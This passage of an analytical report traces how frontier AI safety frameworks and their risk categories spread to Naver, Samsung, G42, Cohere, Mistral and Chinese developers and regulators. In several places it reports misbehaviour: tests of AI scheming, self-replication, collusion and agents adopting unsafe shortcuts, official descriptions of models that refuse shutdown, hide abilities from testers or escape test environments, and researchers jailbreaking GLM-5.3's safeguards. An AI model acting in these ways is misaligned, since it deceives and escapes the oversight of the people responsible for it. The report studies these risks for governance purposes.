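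The defence justifies different capability thresholds better than it justifies different baselines or definitions of harm. A company that releases open weights may have good reason to act at a lower level of capability than one with a closed service. The type of product seems less relevant to whether evaluators should compare a model with the tools of 2021 or with a rival's latest release. Companies could agree on a baseline and on what counts as severe harm, and publish their results in those terms, before anyone knows enough to set a numerical limit for biological weapons.

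Some of the companies want more consistency between developers. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise the evidence they require. Google DeepMind has said that its framework will reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

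OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of common threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI suggests judging AI's abilities partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it has not said where the first limit should be. Perplexity reflects a model's general ability, so agreeing on a perplexity limit would not settle how much help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack is too much.

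## What did signatories in Europe, Canada, Korea and the Gulf adopt?

None of the six signatories in Europe, Canada, Korea and the Gulf adopted the full list of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only American signatories name all three. G42 adopted biological weapons and cyberattacks. Naver named biochemical weapons in 2024 but left them out of its 2026 revision. Cohere and Samsung wrote about other kinds of harm, and Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute have no known framework.

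| Company | Document | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Framework, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Naver | First framework, June 2024 | Yes (biochemical) | – | – | Loss of control |
| Naver | Revision, July 2026 | – | – | – | Physical harm, economic harm, discrimination |
| Cohere | Framework, February 2025 | – | Malware only | – | Discrimination, insecure code, child sexual exploitation |
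| Samsung | On-device framework, by March 2025 | – | – | – | Privacy, toxicity, bias, unreliability |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | – | – | – | – |

### Naver's first framework

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. It announced its AI safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the Seoul commitments. The framework was the first of its kind in the country, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*.

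The English version of Naver (2024) divided the dangers into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse was the development of biochemical weapons. Anthropic had made a similar division the year before, but the distinction is common enough that Naver could have taken it from another source.

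Naver planned to reassess its frontier AI for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Google DeepMind had published the same two numbers exactly a month earlier. Naver doesn't credit Google DeepMind, but two matching figures so soon afterwards are strong evidence that Naver borrowed them.

Naver's version of the rule is less clear than Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's sixfold increase was in effective compute, which can easily grow that much. Naver applied the number to performance, but a model that already answers half the questions on a test correctly can't do six times better. The rule makes sense only if Naver measures performance by the amount of computing, which it said can indicate a system's capabilities. The rule covers when to test a system, but Naver didn't say what test result would count as dangerous, so its staff wouldn't know when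 to stop.

For misuse, Naver used a matrix that seems to be its own design.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system | Release and monitor | Withhold until safeguards are in place |
| Special-purpose system | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

Naver starts with a system's intended use, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start with a model's capabilities. Naver's approach is hard to apply to a language model that can do many things nobody intended, so the company restricts dangerous specialised abilities in systems meant for general use.

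Much of the testing material was Korean too. Naver used three datasets from its own research, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, to make its models safer in a Korean context. Its academic partners included Seoul National University and KAIST. In April 2024 Naver also held a red-teaming challenge covering seven areas, including disinformation, bias and cyberattacks, although its framework did not list cyberattacks as a risk.

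In a post on 19 August, twelve days after the English version of the framework came out, Naver (2024) described misuse again, this time using disinformation and scams as examples. Biochemical weapons may have been a standard example that Naver took from international discussions, while its own research dealt mostly with bias and harmful content.

### Naver's 2026 revision

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, replaced this approach with one for services. Naver now calls the 2024 framework a "Beta". The new version sets out nine risks in a grid of three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three types of harm (physical harm, economic harm and unjust discrimination). It does not mention loss of control, biochemical weapons or the three-month schedule.

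Naver gives three reasons for the change. It is adding AI to more of its services, such as search and shopping, and the same model can create different risks in each. It also increasingly combines its own models with other developers' models, so testing one model is no longer enough. Finally, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Naver uses the law's definition of "high-impact" AI to decide which services need the most scrutiny.

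Under the new system, Naver rates each service by its field, how widely people will use it and how much harm it could do. Services that are in high-impact fields and could do serious harm need an assessment before launch and continued testing afterwards. Naver has already applied its new review process to AI Tab, a product it unveiled in June, according to Edaily, a Korean news outlet.

A biological attack would fit in the part of the grid that covers physical harm to members of society, but Naver doesn't say that it tests for one. Its method could also miss the danger, because a narrow shopping service might rate as low risk even if the model behind it could give useful advice on making a weapon. Naver could reasonably argue that the developers of the outside models it uses are better placed to run such tests on them, but that wouldn't cover the models Naver builds itself.

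After Naver's revision, ten of the twelve companies with frameworks name biological or chemical weapons, down from eleven, and six name loss of control, autonomy or misalignment, down from seven.

### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers whether the AI in a consumer device protects its owner's privacy and works reliably, and does not deal with severe risks.

Samsung describes two main processes. In the first, staff check the quality of training data, look for privacy problems and keep records of the data and models. In the second, they use public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks the model in an isolated environment. If the team finds a weakness, the developers might retrain the model or switch to a safer one before the team tests again. Samsung sets no threshold at which it would withhold a model.

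These are sensible checks for a phone or a television. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world, so Samsung could have argued in its framework that the pledge did not yet apply to its products, but it didn't.

It is also unclear which pledge Samsung meant its safety framework to fulfill. Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, says the company joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and fulfilled it by, among other things, announcing the framework. Fourteen companies made that pledge on 22 May 2024, and it is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed, according to AGORA. The pledge's text in "The World and Japan" Database (2024) includes promises to offer AI services that help socially vulnerable people and to work on problems facing society.

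Samsung may have confused the two names, because the promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On the same page, Samsung lists "dangerous information" among the risks it tests for. Samsung doesn't explain the term, which could include instructions for making weapons.

### G42 and its outside advisers

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. In its press release, G42 (2025) said the framework reinforced its commitment to the Seoul pledge.

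METR quotes the framework's two thresholds. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, or helps design new weapons that could do much more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

G42's biological threshold resembles those of the large American developers, but it refers to a novice where Anthropic's refers to a science graduate. A novice needs more help from a model than a graduate does to get the same result, so models could reach G42's threshold later than Anthropic's.

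G42's online summary describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible future additions to its list. According to the press release, however, the framework's thresholds already covered "autonomous decision-making risks". The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) also included autonomous operations among the areas G42 would examine. Readers of either could therefore have thought that G42's list was longer than it was.

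G42 set out four levels of safeguards for releasing models and another four for protecting them from theft. At the second release level, it filters prompts and monitors use in real time. Models at the lowest security level might be suitable for open-source release. G42 also promised annual external reviews and launched a public leaderboard that tests models on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, although G42 set no threshold for chemical weapons.

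G42 says that METR and SaferAI helped to develop its framework. This is the best-documented route by which the shared categories reached a signatory outside the United States. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for developers behind the leading companies, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. G42's framework leaves out automated AI research, whether or not G42 used that template.

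American partners might also have influenced G42. The press release names Microsoft and the chip designers NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as existing partners. The US government controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so G42 had a clear interest in appearing trustworthy to American companies and officials, and a published safety framework could help with that.

However, neither the press release nor the summary mentions export licences or presents the framework as a condition of getting chips. The framework's contents don't suggest an American partner's influence either. Microsoft's framework, for example, covers a wider range of risks than G42's. Access to chips may help explain why G42 wanted a framework, but METR and SaferAI are more likely to have influenced which risks it named.

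The Technology Innovation Institute is also in Abu Dhabi and signed at Seoul on the same day as G42. Unlike G42, it was still on METR's list of signatories without a framework in December 2025.

### Cohere's case against catastrophic risks

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced its framework on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) linked the framework to the Seoul pledge but wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". This matches the concerns its head, Aidan Gomez, named when the company signed.

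In the framework itself, Cohere (2025) rated four examples of harm by their likelihood and severity when a business uses its models.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software that handles a company's private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation | Writing abusive stories | Low | Very high |
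| Malware | Writing code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere had three main reasons for choosing harms like these. First, it thought that studies of catastrophic risks often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen and reliable methods for testing it. Second, a customer such as a bank that uses a model on its own servers controls who has access and what they may do, so Cohere considered malicious use less likely than with a public chatbot. Third, Cohere wanted to show that its safeguards worked, which it can do only for risks that it can measure or observe. It still accepted that long-term risks were important to consider.

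Cohere's argument about evidence relied on a review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Three of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere. Two others were from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which also gave Cohere feedback on its framework. The review covered four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks:

- In the first, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers thought the models could help, but they did not compare them with an ordinary internet search.
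- RAND gave some of its 45 participants internet access and others both the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher.
- OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and found no statistically significant benefit.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave few details of its method.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They also argued that information is only an early step towards an attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent in a laboratory and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had linked better information to success at those later steps.

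Cohere overstated part of this when it wrote that existing research "does not systematically compare" language models with tools such as the internet, because three of the four studies in the review had made that comparison. The point about later steps is stronger. Even so, a study of 45 or 100 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the models gave no help.

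### Replies to Cohere

The main reply is that a company can set a threshold without believing that its current models are dangerous, because thresholds are for deciding in advance how to respond to a risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover CBRN threats, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, although it says methods for assessing autonomy are still developing.

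Cohere could answer that a threshold nobody can measure provides false reassurance. That is a fair criticism of vague thresholds, and most companies have some, but the uncertainty is also a reason to keep testing. Peppin and colleagues themselves recommended better studies of the whole path to an attack, and a company could commit to running them as its models improve.

Cohere's rule for releasing models would not replace such tests. Its "bright line" is that a new model must show no significant regression from earlier versions in its evaluations. A model that was as secure and unbiased as the last one but much better at planning laboratory work would pass, because an increase in ability is not a regression. The rule could catch this danger only if Cohere tested for it and counted a higher score as a regression.

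The emphasis on business customers has a similar weakness. Cohere offers private deployments in which it has no access to customers' data, and it relies on those customers to monitor use. A bank's employees may be less likely than anonymous users to misuse a model, but Cohere would also be less likely to find out if they did.

New evidence has weakened the objection, especially for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Cohere said it would focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and by 2026 these included AI-assisted cyberattacks.

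The evidence on biological weapons has also changed. METR notes that, before adding safeguards, OpenAI found its deep research system was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI was assessing its own system, and the assessment did not involve anyone making a weapon, so the finding doesn't fully answer the point about later steps. But it makes the older studies, which tested weaker models, harder to rely on.

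Cohere could still say that these findings concern more advanced models than its own. METR's template shows how a company in that position could include the risks anyway. The developer runs inexpensive benchmarks to check that its models remain well below the leading models of, for example, early 2024. Once a model passes that level, fuller tests and stronger safeguards apply. A company far behind the leaders would have little to do at first, but it would have a plan for when its models caught up.

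Cohere makes a stronger case for including discrimination in hiring than for leaving out biological weapons and cyberattacks. Hiring discrimination is a well-documented harm that could affect many people, and a company that sells tools for handling CVs should test for it. Cohere could still do so if it added biological weapons and cyberattacks to its framework.

### Mistral

Mistral, the only European signatory, had not published a framework by 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine developers, with 0.33 points out of a possible 4.3, and urged it to publish a full framework and explain who is responsible for safety. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had to rely on public evidence. Mistral may have safety practices they could not see.

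The institute also says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it is not a neutral judge of this. One Mistral employee, Marie Pellat, co-wrote the review that Cohere cited, which hints at similar scepticism among Mistral's staff, but a paper with authors from many organisations is not a statement of company policy. Cohere published its reasons for rejecting the usual list, so others can challenge them, whereas Mistral has no framework in which to explain its position.

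Mistral may nonetheless have assessed some of these risks privately. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists it among the signatories of the EU code, which requires them to consider CBRN threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

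## How far did the list spread in China?

Chinese researchers and government bodies have taken up most of the list, but no Chinese signatory is known to have published a framework containing it. Together, the 2025 and 2026 editions of China's national AI safety guidance cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development. The pledge that many large Chinese developers signed in December 2024 is much vaguer about risks and sets no threshold at which a company would stop.

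### The three signatories

Zhipu.ai, or Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although the creators of the commitments had approached others beforehand. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes Zhipu as a start-up with the third-largest share of China's market for language models sold to businesses. MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025. None of the three had a framework when METR counted in December 2025.

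In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published, but its July 2026 index found none. Z.ai probably didn't withdraw a framework in between, because the November edition contradicted itself. Elsewhere in that edition, in an assessment of how companies treat risks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted three times that it had found no public framework. The edition covered eight companies, and all five American ones had published frameworks, so the three without one must have been DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

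The mistaken entry may have come from the institute's survey of companies, since the institute based its November entry for Anthropic on Anthropic's reply. Z.ai's entry had almost the same wording as OpenAI's, perhaps because both companies picked the same answer from a list. If Z.ai did reply that it had a framework, it may have meant an internal document.

Disbelief in severe risks does not obviously explain why Z.ai failed to publish. In October 2025, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only leader of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index to sign the letter.

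The institute's reviewers thought Z.ai relied too heavily on the government. They attributed its grade largely to Chinese regulation and called leaving the most serious risks entirely to official guidance "complete passivity". But rules from August 2023 require companies like Z.ai to register generative AI models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A company already bound by these rules may see little benefit in also publishing a framework that no Chinese official has asked for.

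### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer counts sixteen of them as additions to the Seoul group, so one, presumably Zhipu, was already in it.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led work on the pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced it. The pledge is voluntary, but this backing gives it more weight. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations and drew up an earlier industry pledge. Singer reports that the recommendations later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms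 and deepfakes. Companies that signed in 2024 therefore had reason to expect that parts of the new pledge might become rules.

The table compares the two pledges, relying on Singer and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* for descriptions and quotations of the Chinese text.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Always assess risks (I) | "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" |
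| Over the model's life | Assess risks throughout, and "as appropriate" before and during training (I) | "continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle", including red-teaming and alignment checks |
| Thresholds | Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | None |
| Safeguards | Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds (III) | Set up ways to manage "security vulnerabilities and other risks" and fix them promptly |
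| Halting | Stop if no safeguard is sufficient (IV) | None |
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources (VI) | Build organisational structures for the security of frontier systems |
| Transparency | Report on implementation, with exceptions (VII) | Be open about models' capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Broader security requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
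| Open-source models | No separate commitment | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
| Wider benefits | Help address "the world's greatest challenges" | Use frontier models to solve global challenges |

The Chinese text has no red lines. Singer suggests that this is because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have seemed too restrictive. Because the text has none, a company can keep its promises without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release, so it does not need the kind of framework that the Seoul signatories promised.

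Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. Singer's evidence is that the two sets of commitments are similar, with some identical language, and that China has a habit of launching a domestic version of an idea before converging with the international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

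The shared wording is good evidence of borrowing, but much of the Chinese text could have come from an earlier document, the White House commitments of July 2023. Those also covered red-teaming, openness about what models can do, research on risks and the use of AI on large social problems. Like the Chinese text, they had no thresholds or promise to halt. The Seoul commitments are still the more likely source, because they were only seven months old and their creators had approached Chinese companies about them.

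The Chinese commitments did little to spread the risk categories. The alignment checks are somewhat relevant to loss of control, but the clauses above don't name weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The pledge's backers updated it at the World AI Conference in July 2025, when five more companies signed. Under the new version, companies should assess the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls this a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, which suggests that the new version doesn't name biological weapons.

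Companies may be testing for more risks than they have promised to. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but it has not published the results.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

The closest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It has two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protections and oversight before going further. When it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or public release.

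The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework recommends benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to measure how close a model is to that line. Developers would also predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The framework is much closer than the Chinese industry pledge to what the Seoul signatories promised, but other developers don't have to adopt it.

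The laboratory has also tested other developers' models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, list seven areas of risk from the first round of tests:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

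All of these except collusion had appeared in some form in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind by the time the Shanghai framework came out. The report cites all three companies and METR when introducing the idea of frontier risks, and it takes a distinction between AI that helps attackers and AI that attacks on its own from Google. The list also includes persuasion and self-replication, although OpenAI had removed both from its main categories by then. Shanghai's researchers evidently drew on several foreign lists and did not follow every later revision.

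The February 2026 edition updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It covered thirteen models, including Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. An outside laboratory was testing models from two Seoul signatories for severe risks, although neither company had published its own thresholds.

In one set of cyber tests, the researchers gave AI agents puzzles that required breaking into a server and finding hidden text. The agents solved many of the easy and moderately hard puzzles, but they consistently failed those that required long-range planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In a second test, the researchers used 32 simulated environments to find out whether agents could carry out an attack on their own, from finding a weakness to exploiting it.

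The tests of "uncontrolled AI R&D" show how a category can change as it spreads. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents that store memories and build their own tools would pick up unsafe shortcuts or reuse harmful tools. The agents did, and reminding them to act safely gave only superficial protection. The experiments reveal little about whether a model could speed up AI research, which is OpenAI's and Anthropic's main concern, so the Chinese and American tests have less in common than their shared label implies.

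### The national AI Safety Governance Framework

China's government has its own, much broader list. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of the country's AI standards, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the European standards project SESEC's copy of the official translation.

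TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 a year later, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The document's acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, including job losses, dependence on AI tools and politically sensitive content.

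The risks in Version 2.0 included weapons and loss of control. It warned that extremists or terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", and recommended excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data. To keep humans in control, it suggested circuit breakers that could shut a system down in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

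TC260's category differs slightly from the CBRN list in that it includes missiles and has no separate entry for radiological weapons. If TC260 had simply copied the category from an American framework, it would probably have kept the same four kinds of weapon.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that the main change was the new version's focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

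TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a separate section on cyberattacks. The section lists three dangers: unskilled attackers gaining advanced abilities, defences falling behind, and agents launching attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Another passage describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test and enter real systems.

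The preface comes close to the third item on the common list, automated AI research. It says AI is showing signs of improving itself in an accelerating cycle, and warns that the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what humans can predict or control. This is closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's concern than the Shanghai tests are, but the warning is general and doesn't define how fast would be too fast.

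| Chinese document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Alignment checks only | None |
| Shanghai framework and tests | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes, with a different meaning | Yes | Yellow and red lines |
| National framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile (2.0) | Yes | Self-improvement (3.0) | Yes | Grades of risk |

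Version 2.0 of the national framework grades AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely people use them, whereas company thresholds usually depend on what a model could help someone do. A modest model that controls a power grid could therefore get a higher national grade than a capable research model with few users. Version 3.0 also has what an interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) called red lines for downloading and using open-source models. These red lines prohibit certain conduct and do not set a level of capability at which a developer must stop.

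The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and thought following it would also earn customers' trust. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

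Standards for catastrophic risks have developed more slowly. The 2023 rules require pre-release assessments that cover socialist values, discrimination, fair commercial practice, individual rights and reliability. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks under similar headings. Chinese companies therefore have detailed requirements for what their models produce, but mostly general advice on weapons and loss of control.

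### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai took steps that resembled following a safety framework. It announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained the model for this by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. During the delay, the company planned to test and strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners used the model.

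Z.ai's own test results gave it reason for caution. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Z.ai's score rose from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4, but the two American models still scored higher. Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation that these abilities had developed faster than it expected, especially in the later stages of an attack.

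Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and publicly cited safety as its reason. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer doing this, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It released the weights on 28 August.

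These steps follow much of the process in the Seoul pledge. But Z.ai announced only the length of the delay, not what its safeguards had to achieve before it ended. A framework might have required, for example, that any model scoring above 50 on ExploitBench stay private until expert attackers failed to get past its safeguards in 99 of 100 attempts. Outsiders could then have judged whether Z.ai was ready to release the weights on 28 August.

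Tests after the release suggest that such a condition would have mattered. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Better safeguards might not have solved the problem either, since Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. A pre-release risk estimate for an open model therefore needs to cover the model with its safeguards removed.

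Z.ai also had a serious argument for releasing the model. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and offered free scans to people who maintain open-source software. Hugging Face had used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to investigate the breach by OpenAI's models after American models refused to help. Under a published framework, Z.ai could have weighed these benefits, but it would have had to explain why they outweighed the help to attackers.

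Other Chinese developers may be moving in the same direction. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, did not sign at Seoul. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

### Seoul, the state or the same risks?

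Chinese organisations could have borrowed the categories from abroad through Seoul, the state could have adopted them for its own purposes, or people in China could have recognised the same dangers independently.

There is clear evidence of borrowing, but the list can't have come from the text of the Seoul pledge, which named no risks. Shanghai's researchers cited the American companies and METR. In a November 2025 report on AI security, CAICT referred to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers. It evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could produce complete attack code, which is similar to the American companies' interest in how much a model helps novices.

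In China, the list appeared first in the work of a research laboratory and a standards committee, rather than in the signatories' documents. Neither organization had signed the Seoul commitments, which suggests that signing did not bring the list to China. DeepSeek, which also did not sign, has reportedly tested for two of the risks. Seoul probably had more influence on the Chinese industry commitments, though it may have influenced their procedures and not their risk categories.

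Government bodies guided both the industry commitments and the national framework. They had also begun treating AI as a possible source of emergencies. A national emergency plan from February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April Xi Jinping called for systems of early warning and emergency response. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That view, together with the wish for economic growth, would explain why official documents name severe dangers without requiring companies to commit in advance to stopping.

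State leadership better explains who put the categories into Chinese policy than where they came from. TC260 could have adapted ideas from abroad. Version 3.0 refers to industry reports of models misbehaving, and its example of a model that escaped a test and entered real systems resembles OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face. Even a concern based on evidence may have reached China through foreign companies' disclosures.

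The main evidence for an independent response is the unusual grouping of weapons in the national framework and Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3. Z.ai found a worrying ability in its own model, and it could have decided to delay releasing the weights without any pledge or government guidance. But it also had an example in Anthropic, which in April 2026 had limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Z.ai's access programme for security partners was similar.

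Chinese researchers seem to have taken much of their list from foreign developers, while government bodies chose which risks to include in national guidance and described them in their own terms. Z.ai then acted on one of those risks when its own tests gave it reason to. Z.ai could argue that following Beijing's guidance is consistent with commitment II, but it also promised to publish its own thresholds, which the national framework doesn't supply.

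## Was it peer pressure or learning?

Peer pressure and learning both seem to have mattered, to different degrees at different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI did a lot of their own work on the dangers they named. The large American companies that came later probably published because others had done so and a deadline was near, although Meta also did its own analysis. G42 relied on outside advisers, and Naver borrowed from a leading developer. These are inferences from public documents, which may read much the same whether a company found the evidence convincing or wanted to look responsible.

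### Four explanations

Learning means adopting a practice because evidence or expert argument shows that it works or is needed. Emulation, the research term for peer pressure, means adopting a practice because respected peers have it and not having it looks bad. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus among political scientists that policies spread mainly through learning, emulation and competition.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate these mechanisms by studying how anti-smoking laws spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They reasoned that a city had more chance to learn about a law when many other cities in its state had adopted it. They took following the nearest larger neighbour as a sign of imitation, their word for emulation, in which a city cares about who has a policy rather than about the policy and its effects.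 The study found evidence of both learning and imitation, and also of economic competition and coercion by state governments. Imitation faded sooner than the other mechanisms, and larger cities relied on it less.

That approach worked partly because public health researchers had measured the effects of anti-smoking laws, and few cities had repealed the laws. Shipan and Volden warn that when evidence of success is limited, it is harder to tell what adopters are learning from one another. Safety frameworks have this problem. In February 2025, nobody could point to a catastrophe that a framework had prevented. A company could learn from tests and experts that a risk was real, but it had little way of learning whether frameworks reduced that risk.

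*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are uncertain, and normative pressure spreads through professions and their networks. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) similarly describes how communities of experts help spread policies between countries.

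This research suggests two alternative explanations to learning and emulation. Companies may have expected governments to require frameworks, or they may have taken the same list from the same advisers. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

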